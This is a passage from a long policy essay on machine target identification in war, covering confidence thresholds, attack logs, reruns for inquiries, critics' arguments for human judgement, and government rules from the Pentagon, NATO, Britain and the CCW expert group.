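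People can also make these choices away from the fighting. Sassòli finds it more reasonable to expect lawful conduct from someone designing a weapon in "a peaceful workplace" than from a soldier on the battlefield. Larry Lewis, in a paper for the American research organisation CNA (2018), offers some evidence that decisions made earlier are better. After an incident in May 2009 that killed at least 26 Afghan civilians, by American estimates, the international force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations. For instance, it studied normal civilian activity in an area and placed snipers beforehand so that troops would rely less on artillery or bombs. The civilian casualties it caused fell over time, with no apparent harm to its missions. Lewis attributes much of this to soldiers having fewer decisions to make under immediate pressure. But the force also improved its training and guidance,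 and none of these changes involved a software threshold.

A stated threshold gives a commander control only if someone with authority over the attack chose it, knowing what errors it allowed. When a unit runs the developer's default setting, anyone can read the number, but no one in command has decided to accept the errors it allows. There is also no agreed standard for judging the choice. In a reply to Heller, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Marta Bo (2025) notes that states disagree about how much error is tolerable. She asks whether a weapon would be inherently indiscriminate if it were wrong 50 or 70 per cent of the time.

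Pacholska, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that military AI raises no unique issues for state responsibility, though it may complicate individual responsibility. A government could not escape responsibility for its own weapon by saying that a contractor chose the confidence threshold, but an inquiry would have to know who chose it to hold a person responsible. Arkin's list of people who might be accountable includes scientists, industrialists, policymakers, commanders and soldiers. A list that long is little help unless someone recorded who made the decision.

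### The same standard every time

A soldier's standard for identifying targets changes with his circumstances. Trabucco and Heller collect research showing that noise, heat, lack of sleep, time pressure and fear impair the attention and judgement that identification requires. Gunners who expect to see the enemy are more likely to identify an unknown vehicle as an enemy one. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think that other people were holding guns.

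One of their two test cases comes from an incident that Lewis describes. In May 2011, American soldiers in Afghanistan's Kunar province saw people on a nearby ridge who appeared to be digging and moving rocks. The enemy had attacked the soldiers' post every day for the previous week. The soldiers saw no headscarves, so they assumed the people were men, and one person seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. They were in fact girls cutting grass with metal sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one girl and wounded four.

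Trabucco and Heller break the identification into four tasks. The observer had to recognise the clothes as civilian, avoid mistaking any of them for a fighter's distinctive sign, recognise the activity as grass-cutting and recognise the sickles as sickles. The daily attacks would not have influenced a machine, but it would have needed to tell a sickle from a rifle across a valley, and they admit that current systems struggle to recognise objects in many combat situations. The best figure they give for a machine is "nearly 95 percent accuracy" in identifying the type of weapon a person is carrying. That figure is for PatScan, a security product that scans people as they walk through a doorway or turnstile.

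The evidence that people make mistakes is much stronger than the evidence that machines make fewer. In the 1991 Gulf War, American fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles destroyed. By Lewis's count, it also caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the major combat phase in Iraq in 2003. He found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. Trabucco and Heller cite him as saying that it caused nearly half of *all* civilian casualties in that war, which is a much bigger claim because it would include the Taliban's victims.

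Even the correct figure is a share of the casualties, so it does not show how often soldiers misidentify people. Bo doubts that a meaningful comparison is possible without such a benchmark. Heller replies that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress and that there are extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. The psychological research helps, but shooting statistics measure whether soldiers hit what they aim at, which the soldiers in Kunar did.

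The argument about testing applies even if machines are not yet better than humans. Testers can run a model on a hundred thousand images before deployment, and the same model with the same settings will normally give the same scores the next day. Heller adds that a machine can train around the clock and needs no simulated fear, whereas no army can expose recruits to a realistic fear of death. Bo objects that an accuracy rate measured on one sample may not hold in new circumstances. Heller answers that training cannot prepare soldiers for every circumstance either.

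That answer is fair, but it leaves out how the errors are distributed. Suppose an unfamiliar kind of camouflage netting makes farm lorries look like missile launchers. A hundred soldiers will disagree about what they are seeing, unless they all share an expectation, as the soldiers in Kunar did. Drones running the same model are likely to make the same mistake, with no disagreement among them to expose it. Uniformity does make the mistake easier to fix afterwards, since a single correction can go to every drone, while an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one.

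A pre-deployment test is useful only if it resembles the conditions of use, including the people around the machine. Lewis reports that drones in Afghanistan had ten times the rate of civilian-casualty incidents of manned aircraft, despite excellent cameras and precise weapons. He attributes this partly to complicated lines of command and poor information sharing, and notes that the finding was specific to that time and place. People piloted these drones remotely, but a test of the cameras would not have revealed the problem.

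A machine may also change after its test. Sassòli starts from a definition of autonomous weapons as systems that can "learn or adapt" as circumstances change, and Lewis warns that traditional testing will not suit them. If a weapon keeps learning in the field, the version in use is no longer the one the testers approved. An army that wants the same standard every time has to freeze the model and test it again after each update.

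### A record made during the attack

After a mistaken attack, investigators usually have to ask the people who made it, who may be protecting a career or a friend. Even honest witnesses can be wrong about what they saw. When the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew believed the aircraft was descending to attack. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing, and this data did not depend on what the crew expected to see.

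A targeting system can keep a record of each identification it makes. The image, the score, the threshold and the software version are already in the computer's memory when the weapon acts or a proposed target appears on a screen, so saving them requires no judgement about the attack. An officer who mistakes a bus for a tank relies on an impression of its shape and movement, which isn't saved automatically.

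Arkin's more ambitious proposal is that robots serving alongside soldiers could independently monitor the conduct of all parties, "providing evidence and reporting infractions". In slides on the website of NDIA, the American defence-industry association, he asks whether technology could document crimes and careless mistakes as well as make them less likely. He repeated the claim in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020). Monitoring people's conduct is much harder for a robot than logging its own scores. To report that a soldier has shot a prisoner, it must first recognise that the victim had surrendered or was wounded. Arkin himself calls recognising people who are out of the fight a profound technical challenge. A camera that only kept the footage would avoid the problem by leaving the judgement to investigators.

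In Trabucco and Heller's summary, Arkin's robots are "objective and incorruptible reporters". A computer has no reputation to protect, but the unit that operates it, the force that bought it and the company that built it all do. Any of them might decide what the system records or how long to keep the record. The record is therefore more trustworthy than a soldier's account only if the people it could embarrass cannot switch off the recording or edit or delete the record.

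An attack log also leaves out decisions made before the attack. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, propose that developers keep a database for each system, listing its autonomous functions, the techniques behind them, their known risks and the people responsible at every stage from design to deployment. The idea comes partly from aviation, where crash investigators look for failures across the aircraft's whole life. With such a database, an inquiry could trace a threshold of 0.80 back to whoever approved it. The database is still only a recommendation, and Conn, Assaad and Tessier warn that cause and effect can be hard to establish when many components interact.

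### Running the identification again

Investigators can give a stored model the original image again, whereas they cannot recreate the expectations and lack of sleep of the officer who saw the bus. They can also edit the image, for example by removing the mud from the roof, shortening the shadow or turning the vehicle a few degrees, and see how the score changes. If shortening the shadow lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.45, to use invented figures, they would learn that the score had depended heavily on the shadow, which the log would not show. They can also rerun earlier identifications with a threshold of 0.90 and count how many known mistakes it would have prevented and how many real targets it would have missed.

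All this requires the exact model, its settings and the full original input, including any data from other sensors or databases. For a small image classifier aboard a drone, that may mean keeping a few files. Preserving the input is harder when the software draws on live intelligence feeds, which will have changed by the time of the inquiry. War on the Rocks reports that Maven ran Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, during the war with Iran. Language models often generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer on a second run. Investigators might have to run the model hundreds of times to learn how often it produces the same target, and they still might not learn why it did so originally.

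With a decision-support system, a rerun repeats only the software's part. It can reproduce the label and score shown for the bus, but the officer's decision to approve is as hard to reproduce as any other human decision. Bo's broader objection to comparing humans with machines applies here, because most of the systems now in use combine the two, and the errors of each affect the other. An autonomous weapon allows a fuller reconstruction of the identification, though people still chose its target profile, search area and threshold.

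### The parallel with discrimination in hiring

The closest civilian argument comes from the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). When a manager turns down a job applicant, it is hard to prove that race or sex was the reason, because the manager may hide the reason or not know it. If an algorithm ranks the applicants, investigators can examine the data that trained it and the outcome that its designers told it to predict. They can also change one applicant's details and see whether the ranking changes. Kleinberg and his colleagues argue that investigators generally have to run a learned algorithm, not just read its code, to find out what it will do. They also say that the benefit depends on regulation that requires firms to keep the necessary records and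 open them to scrutiny.

Much of this also applies to targeting. A soldier who saw a rifle in someone else's hands because he was holding one himself is like the manager who does not know his own reasons, and questioning him will not reveal them. Software designers in both fields have to specify what counts as success and how bad each kind of error is. Heller also notes that scientists have reduced bias in AI systems outside the military. He thinks it is almost impossible to improve soldiers in combat in the same way.

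However, a rerun provides more direct evidence on the legal question in hiring than in targeting. Discrimination cases often depend on whether an applicant would have been treated the same if only their race or sex had been different, and investigators can test almost exactly that by rerunning the algorithm. Under the law of targeting, the questions are whether the vehicle was a military objective and whether the attackers did everything feasible to verify it. A rerun can show that the software was reacting to a shadow, but somebody still has to find out who was on the bus. An employer can also track how the people it hired perform, and a court can order it to hand over its data. After an air strike, the attacker may never reach the wreck, and the families of the dead seldom have access to a court that can make an armed force produce its model.

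## The case that thresholds and logs cannot replace human judgement

Critics of machine identification object that neither a threshold nor a log supplies the human judgement that should come before an attack, even if the threshold is explicit and the log exact. This is the ICRC's general position. It holds that machines may carry out technical tasks, but the people who plan, order or carry out an attack must decide whether it is lawful and answer for that decision.

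Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots hold a similar view. So do the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, the political theorist Elke Schwarz, and the Italian academics Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher. Between them they make four arguments, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others.

### What a score leaves out

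*The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) describes automated target identification as a search for similarities between training data and the data the system holds on a population. A high score shows a close likeness, but whether a target is lawful often depends on something else, such as a person's intent. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He loses his protection from attack while taking the weapons if he means to help the enemy, but keeps it if he wants them for himself, though a camera would record the same theft either way.

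Surrender is just as hard to recognise, and a person can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. Some states, including Canada and the United States, take a white flag as a request to talk, while others, including France and Belgium, take it as surrender. The ICRC adds that a soldier laying down a rifle may look much the same on a sensor as one about to shoulder it, and that a wounded soldier may gesture incoherently because of pain.

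A stricter threshold does not solve the problem of recognising surrender. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 limits attacks to candidates that look more like the software's examples of enemy soldiers, but a man who has just surrendered is still in uniform. Standing in the open with his hands up, he might score higher than a comrade firing from behind a wall. Designers could train the software to recognise surrender, but they would need examples of the many ways people surrender.

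An object's status can change while its appearance stays the same. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. Viveros Álvarez worries that if fighters misuse one ambulance, the software could begin to treat all ambulances as targets.

The ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it, so the commander must judge at that moment every strike it might make, across the whole area and time in which it operates. The Israeli Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, point out that the enemy could move a radar next to a school in that time.

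The best reply is to restrict what the weapon may attack. The philosopher Susanne Burri, whose view Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, thinks a conscientious commander would use such a weapon only where it can recognise conditions that make killing permissible. The ICRC partly agrees. It would allow autonomous weapons, under further limits, against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because their status rarely changes and they are easier to tell from civilian objects.

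Defenders can argue that people also misread context, as the soldiers in Kunar did. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that people and machines make different mistakes. Testers have caused image software to misidentify school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles, errors a person would easily avoid. Even if a weapon were more accurate than soldiers on average, a person involved in the decision might catch some of its errors. This is a good reason to have a person work with the machine, but it does not show that a person alone would do better.

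Restricting the targets largely resolves the objection for warships at sea or tanks in open country. It is much less effective for attacks on people, because any soldier can be wounded or surrender after the weapon is launched.

### Causes and reasons

Suppose investigators rerun the identification of the bus and find that its shadow raised the confidence score. They have found a cause, but nobody would offer the shadow as a reason for killing the passengers. An officer who had chosen the bus as a target himself might say that it was travelling in a military column. The investigators could then ask who told him that, whether he checked, and why he didn't wait.

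Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* makes the legal version of this argument. The law is built on the assumption that an attacker can state the facts that led him to believe a target was lawful, but a targeting system can neither appear in court nor explain its reasoning. The article goes too far in claiming that the responsible person has disappeared. As the ICRC stresses, a human always decides to launch the weapon, and a court can summon that person. But if a judge asks why the weapon struck a particular vehicle, the commander may only be able to say that the vehicle's score passed the threshold. That explains why he trusted the weapon, but he can't say what he believed about the vehicle because he had no belief about it.

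Amoroso and Tamburrini see a gap in criminal law when software chooses the target. A war crimes conviction requires intent or knowledge. The commander could plead that nobody could have foreseen the software's strange error, and the engineers could plead that they could not test for every battlefield. If both defences are sound, nobody is guilty of an act that would have been a crime had a soldier chosen the target. They argue that making the state pay compensation would not close the gap, because this would repair harm without punishing any individual. They want humans to have enough control over each weapon for a court to assign blame fairly.

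Burri answers that the commander is to blame for using the weapon in an unsuitable place. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that he is to blame only if he could have predicted how it would behave there. In a crowded, fast-changing battle, he may have had no good basis for predicting this. Their reply is persuasive when the weapon's behaviour genuinely surprised the commander, but weaker when he knew he could not predict it and launched the weapon anyway.

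A more fundamental reply is that human judgements are also opaque and follow patterns. Like a hiring manager who does not know why he rejected an applicant, an officer may sincerely give a reason that played no part in his decision. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, concedes much of this. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he separates fast, automatic reasoning from slow deliberation. Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt and invents causes, so people loading muck rakes onto a truck seem to be loading rifles, and a man shooting at a wolf hunting his goats seems hostile.

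Sharkey answers that deliberation can correct these errors if people have time and are not under too much stress, so armed forces should design their controls to allow for it. The critics also argue that an officer's stated reason can be useful even if it poorly describes his actual thinking, because it commits him to claims that others can check. If no military column was on the road that day, or if a careful officer would have looked again, the inquiry has grounds to blame him.

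These answers depend on conditions that are often missing in war. Sharkey wants commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" when they attack. Gunners firing at a target beyond the horizon rarely have that awareness, and soldiers under fire rarely have time to deliberate. It is therefore easier to argue that officers should have more time and information than that human judgement, as armies now exercise it, leaves better reasons behind.

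### From a person to a rate of error

A commander who sets a confidence threshold of 0.90 on a weapon that identifies fighters knows before launch that it may attack some people who are not fighters. He does not know who they will be, and nobody will consider them individually. An officer who judges people one at a time also makes mistakes, perhaps more of them, but he has formed a belief about each person.

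Campaigners against autonomous weapons have long asked for attention to the particular case. Roff and Moyes (2021) note that Article 36 demanded meaningful human control "over individual attacks", though others have used the phrase differently. Sparrow, as quoted by Amoroso and Tamburrini, extends the concern to enemies whom soldiers may lawfully kill. He believes that even in war we must acknowledge the personhood of those we deal with, and that when a weapon selects the target "there is no one who decides" whether that person should live. A confidence threshold has no equivalent of a soldier's choice to spare an enemy he could lawfully shoot.

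Schwarz and her co-author Neil Renic object to what they call systematic killing. They argue that autonomous weapons weaken the moral agency of those who kill and encourage people to devalue their targets.

Viveros Álvarez argues that even a low error rate would endanger thousands of civilians if software proposes targets at an unprecedented rate. Suppose a team approves 20 targets a day and is wrong about 10 per cent of them, which leads to two wrongful attacks. Software that passes 1,000 a day and is wrong about 2 per cent would cause 20. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for rules on autonomous weapons, notes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026) that commanders weigh civilian harm strike by strike, so a thousand strikes in a day could each be lawful and together kill thousands of civilians. She cites American and Israeli claims of 4,000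 targets hit in the first four days of the war in Iran, though that count does not separate out targets found with AI.

Defenders can reply that every way of fighting has an error rate, and that declining to quantify it saves nobody. Someone at risk of a mistaken attack would also have good reason to prefer the method that makes fewer mistakes. Burri rejects the charge of disrespect, comparing the weapon to a lion, which does not insult the prey it hunts.

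Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that Burri reduces a life-and-death decision to a check on whether the target is legitimate. They say their main arguments rest on duties rather than consequences. Good evidence that machines kill fewer innocent people would change the mind of an opponent who judges weapons only by that number, but it would not answer Sparrow's objection.

Sparrow's argument also applies to more than software. An artillery barrage kills people whom no gunner has thought about individually. The ICRC distinguishes autonomous weapons from those whose user chooses a specific target, time and place. That difference is real, but it concerns the choice of attack, and a gunner who chooses a trench may still know nothing about the soldiers in it. Anyone who relies on Sparrow's argument has to either explain why the barrage is acceptable or condemn it too.

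### Approval without control

With a decision-support system, someone approves each attack, but Sharkey doubts that approval is enough to restore the individual decision. Speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which he chairs, he told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that terms such as "in-the-loop" and "human oversight" are too crude. His *Guidelines* set out five levels of control instead.

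| Level | What the software and the person do | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person has time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
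| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects the approval required at level 3 as a safeguard because of automation bias. He cites an experiment on the supervision of Tomahawk missiles in which operators became less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. He has a similar concern about ranked lists of targets at level 2, which would include lists sorted by confidence score, because a hurried officer may simply choose the target at the top.

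Viveros Álvarez also cites Renic and Schwarz, who claim that people working with machines under time pressure tend to favour action over inaction. She draws on Suchman to argue that AI adds uncertainty about where data came from and how reliable the resulting information is. An officer looking at a finished recommendation may be unable to check either.

If an officer approves a target that turns out to be a bus, the officer is the obvious person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happens in civilian systems. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

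One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level around the core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish agrees that the operators made it worse, but engineers had designed the misleading control room, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

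Elish's cases are not military, but a targeting log could have the same effect. The log of the bus attack records that an operator pressed "approve" after six seconds, but it may include nothing about the people who chose the threshold and the training data. An accurate log can therefore lead people to blame the last person in the chain, unless investigators also have records that identify the others.

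Commanders have always approved attacks based on reports they could not check themselves, so defenders of automated target identification can reasonably argue that the remedy for a badly informed officer is better training and a better screen. The ICRC commissioned a report on decision-support systems, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from Arthur Holland Michel. In its comments on the report, the ICRC agrees that such systems can help commanders use all the information available, and it asks that users be able to understand and challenge an output, compare it with another source, take time over it and reject it.

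The critics answer that machine-learning software makes these conditions hard to meet. A commander can ask an analyst how she knows that a vehicle is a tank, and may hear doubt in her voice. According to the ICRC, a complex system can merge several steps that people used to carry out separately into one output, so the officer can only choose whether to trust it. Even an officer who wants to check the output may then be unable to spot an error. Speed is also one of the main reasons armies buy the software, and taking time to deliberate reduces it. The objection therefore applies to a particular way of using people. An army could meet it by giving its officers the time and means to check, but would lose some of that speed.

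### What the critics would forbid

The ICRC objects separately to unpredictable weapons and to any machine that targets people. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It worries most about machine learning that lets a weapon's behaviour change after activation, and it compares using an unpredictable weapon to firing blind. Better testing and a model that cannot change after activation could take some weapons outside the proposed ban.

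Better testing would not exempt a weapon from the second ban, which covers autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's 2026 position paper defends that ban mainly on legal grounds, such as the difficulty of recognising surrender. If engineers solved that problem, much of the legal case would weaken. However, the ICRC argued in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) that human control is necessary on ethical as well as legal grounds.

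In August 2026 it complained that a draft text before the United Nations expert group prohibited weapons with unpredictable effects but did not ban targeting people. It proposed wording to cover weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and a rule limiting all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

Campaigners often start with the moral argument. Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 that many organisations had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons "particularly on moral grounds". It also pointed to the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and public conscience in cases treaties don't cover. Hehir adds that greater accuracy would create a new danger, because a weapon that can tell one person from another could help a government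 hunt down particular people or groups.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a default rule that would require the two highest levels of human control for every weapon, so that a person either finds the target or chooses it from the software's suggestions. States could agree on exceptions based on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Defences against incoming missiles could run with only a human veto, because no person could approve each shot in time. An operator could approve targets that the software selects if planners had chosen them in advance and the operator only had to confirm that nothing had changed.

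They would even consider this kind of approval for weapons aimed at people in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas, because the operator could check for anyone wounded or surrendering. Sharkey regards approval alone as unacceptable anywhere. The ICRC's ban would not cover this arrangement, because the ICRC does not define a weapon that waits for approval as autonomous.

The default matters most for weapons that nobody has thought about yet. Under the ICRC's scheme, a new weapon that falls outside the two bans is lawful if it meets the other restrictions, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme requires the higher levels of control until states agree otherwise. They give the British Brimstone missile as a borderline case. An early version could search for targets inside a box that an operator had drawn on a map. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow that,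 so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for the earlier mode, because the operator set only the search area and left the missile to select the target.

Neither scheme would prohibit software that uses a confidence threshold to draw up a list of targets for an officer to choose from.

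## The position of governments: automated identification allowed under conditions

Most governments that buy or build targeting software accept that a machine may identify a target, and sometimes attack it, provided that people set its limits, test it and can find out afterwards how it worked. Nobody has to look at every vehicle on the road, but someone must have decided where the weapon may search and what it may hit. These governments share the defenders' faith in testing and documentation, and the critics' insistence that a person must answer for each attack. How much an armed force must do to comply depends on what words such as "appropriate" and "traceable" mean in the rules.

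### The American directive

The central requirement of Directive 3000.09, in its 2023 text, is that the design of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations expert group in 2018 that no single level of judgement suits every context, and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person. On that reading, a commander who chooses the type of target, the search area and the confidence threshold before launch could satisfy the directive without seeing any candidate target.

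Under the directive's testing rules, a weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. For the drone looking for tanks, that means testing it on camouflaged vehicles and decoys as well as on clean pictures. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. This resembles the two-threshold scheme, except that the trigger is a limit on time and area rather than a low score. A force could add a low score as a further trigger, but the directive does not require this.

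Changes to a weapon after its operational tests require new testing, so a retrained model must be tested again. It is less clear whether a new threshold must be. Altering a threshold fixed in the code changes the software, but moving a setting on the operator's screen from 0.90 to 0.80 could count as ordinary use. The directive does not address thresholds specifically, so each programme has to decide how to treat them.

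Under the directive, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle. The officials approve the weapon as a whole, and the directive does not reserve the choice of confidence threshold for them or any other named person.

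The defence authorisation law for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of a change to the directive. The law for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports to Congress, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators can therefore learn which weapons the Pentagon has approved and under what policy, but neither law requires the Pentagon to give them the log of a particular attack.

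### What "traceable" means at the Pentagon

The directive governs weapons, so it largely doesn't cover software that only proposes targets, such as Maven. But the five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 cover all its AI. Under one of them, AI should be "traceable", by which the Pentagon means that the relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

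The Pentagon's principle of traceability concerns how people built the system and whether its users understand it, which is narrower than being able to trace a particular attack. A programme that documented its training data and design perfectly but saved nothing from the day of an attack could still fairly claim to be traceable in this sense.

Another of the principles, "governable", requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This helps only if someone notices the behaviour, and the effects of a badly chosen threshold may not look like a malfunction because the software is working as configured.

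In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than fielding imperfect systems, and told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. These terms prevent a supplier from forbidding uses that the law allows. A company that thinks its model should not propose targets below a certain confidence score can advise the Pentagon, but a binding limit would have to come from the law or the Pentagon's own rules.

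### NATO, Britain and the Political Declaration

NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. The "explainability and traceability" principle commits them to applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review procedures and through checks at NATO or national level. An investigator would want explainability and traceability separately, but a member could satisfy much of the combined principle with a good review before deployment. The principle is also too general to specify what a unit should save or for how long.

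Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its own principles in 2022. It rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that, like the American formula, allows the amount of involvement to vary with the setting. The principles also require "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout a system's life. In November 2024 the ministry published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that turns the principles into instructions for project teams. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, so an inquiry would know which officer to approach first, though it would still need the project's own papers to find a particular threshold.

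British plans for autonomous targeting drew criticism in November 2026. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the British charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raised concerns about human control, civilian casualties and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. That failure affects thresholds as well as accountability. If a force does not find out who died, it cannot count its false positives, and a log of confident identifications gives it no reason to raise the threshold.

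The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, taking similar ideas beyond the alliance. The declaration is not legally binding. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Its signatories say that they should build military AI with methods, data sources and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". They should test systems for explicit, well-defined uses, and monitor those that continue to learn for any deterioration in essential safety features. They should also train the people who use or approve the systems to understand their limits, partly to reduce automation bias. The declaration is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers decision-support software as well as weapons.

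All these texts assume that the auditor belongs to the armed force or its ministry. An internal audit can still be a real one, because the lawyer or inspector can be independent of the officer who approved the strike. But a court, a journalist or the family of someone killed on the bus can't see the records unless another rule gives them access.

### What the Geneva talks counted as an autonomous weapon

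The widest attempt to agree on common rules has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" between 2024 and 2026. The group's task did not include writing a treaty or deciding whether any later instrument would be legally binding. It worked by consensus, so a single state's objection could block the whole text.

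The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, guided the talks with a draft that he revised as they went on. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Another version followed on 5 June 2026 and a draft final report on 7 July, according to the document list of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026). The group adopted the final report at the end of its last session, which ran from 31 August into the early hours of 5 September.

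Some of the hardest bargaining was over weapons whose targets a person has already picked. A weapon does not count as autonomous if its operator chose the individual target or, in the agreed words, "the specific group of targets". *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (OhmyNews, 2026), an account by a campaigner who attended, reports that the ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets" instead. Pakistan's delegate feared that a group could be defined by a data profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons. A machine that chose its own targets from everyone who fitted the profile would then not count as autonomous.

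They did not get the change, and the campaigner concludes that the talks left the way open to indiscriminate killing. The record of the last afternoon is more reassuring. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech-recognition software, the chair read out an understanding before the text was adopted. It defines a "specific group" as one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous.

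The Pentagon makes nearly the same distinction in its own definitions. An order to attack any tank in a valley would make the drone an autonomous weapon, because its target profile and threshold would determine what it attacked. Pakistan's concern is not fully resolved, because the explanation is in the chair's statement and not in the sentence that the states adopted. A government could still argue for a looser reading, although it would have to argue against the record.

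The chair also recorded that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected wording based on its purpose or primary function. A weapon that can find and attack targets by itself, and that someone uses, therefore stays in the category even if its manufacturer calls it a tool for operators. This matters for systems such as the Patriot batteries that can switch between manual and automatic fire.

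### Control, and the words that disappeared

In den Bosch summarised the agreed elements a week later, at a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility and accountability. The risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly".

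"Indirectly" probably covers a commander who sets a threshold and a search area and then lets the weapon operate on its own. The elements are therefore compatible with weapons that attack without anyone's approval. Sharkey would forbid such weapons, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow them only as an exception.

Delegates disagreed over whether to write "human judgment and control", as in earlier drafts, or "control and human judgment", as in the final one. According to OhmyNews, Egypt objected to the final wording because control means something only if judgement guides it, and a state might claim to comply by fitting the machine with a safety device. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China also wanted judgement first. The United States led the states that wanted control first, which included Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea.

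Ireland and Norway won a sentence that answers much of Egypt's objection. Under it, people "need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary" to comply with humanitarian law, and must put those measures into practice, whatever form their control takes. The campaigner gives as examples narrowing the area and time in which a drone may operate, and making sure that someone can stop it if civilians appear. Setting a confidence threshold is another obvious candidate. A commander who used the developer's default of 0.80 without asking what errors it allowed would find it hard to show that he had exercised judgement about it. However, the sentence does not specify a threshold, and a state could argue that other measures made the number unimportant.

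The July draft had been more demanding. The ICRC praised it for requiring testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and requiring that the functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable and reliable. Paragraph 39(c) also required traceability and explainability. These requirements would have been the clearest international statement of the governments' middle position on identification.

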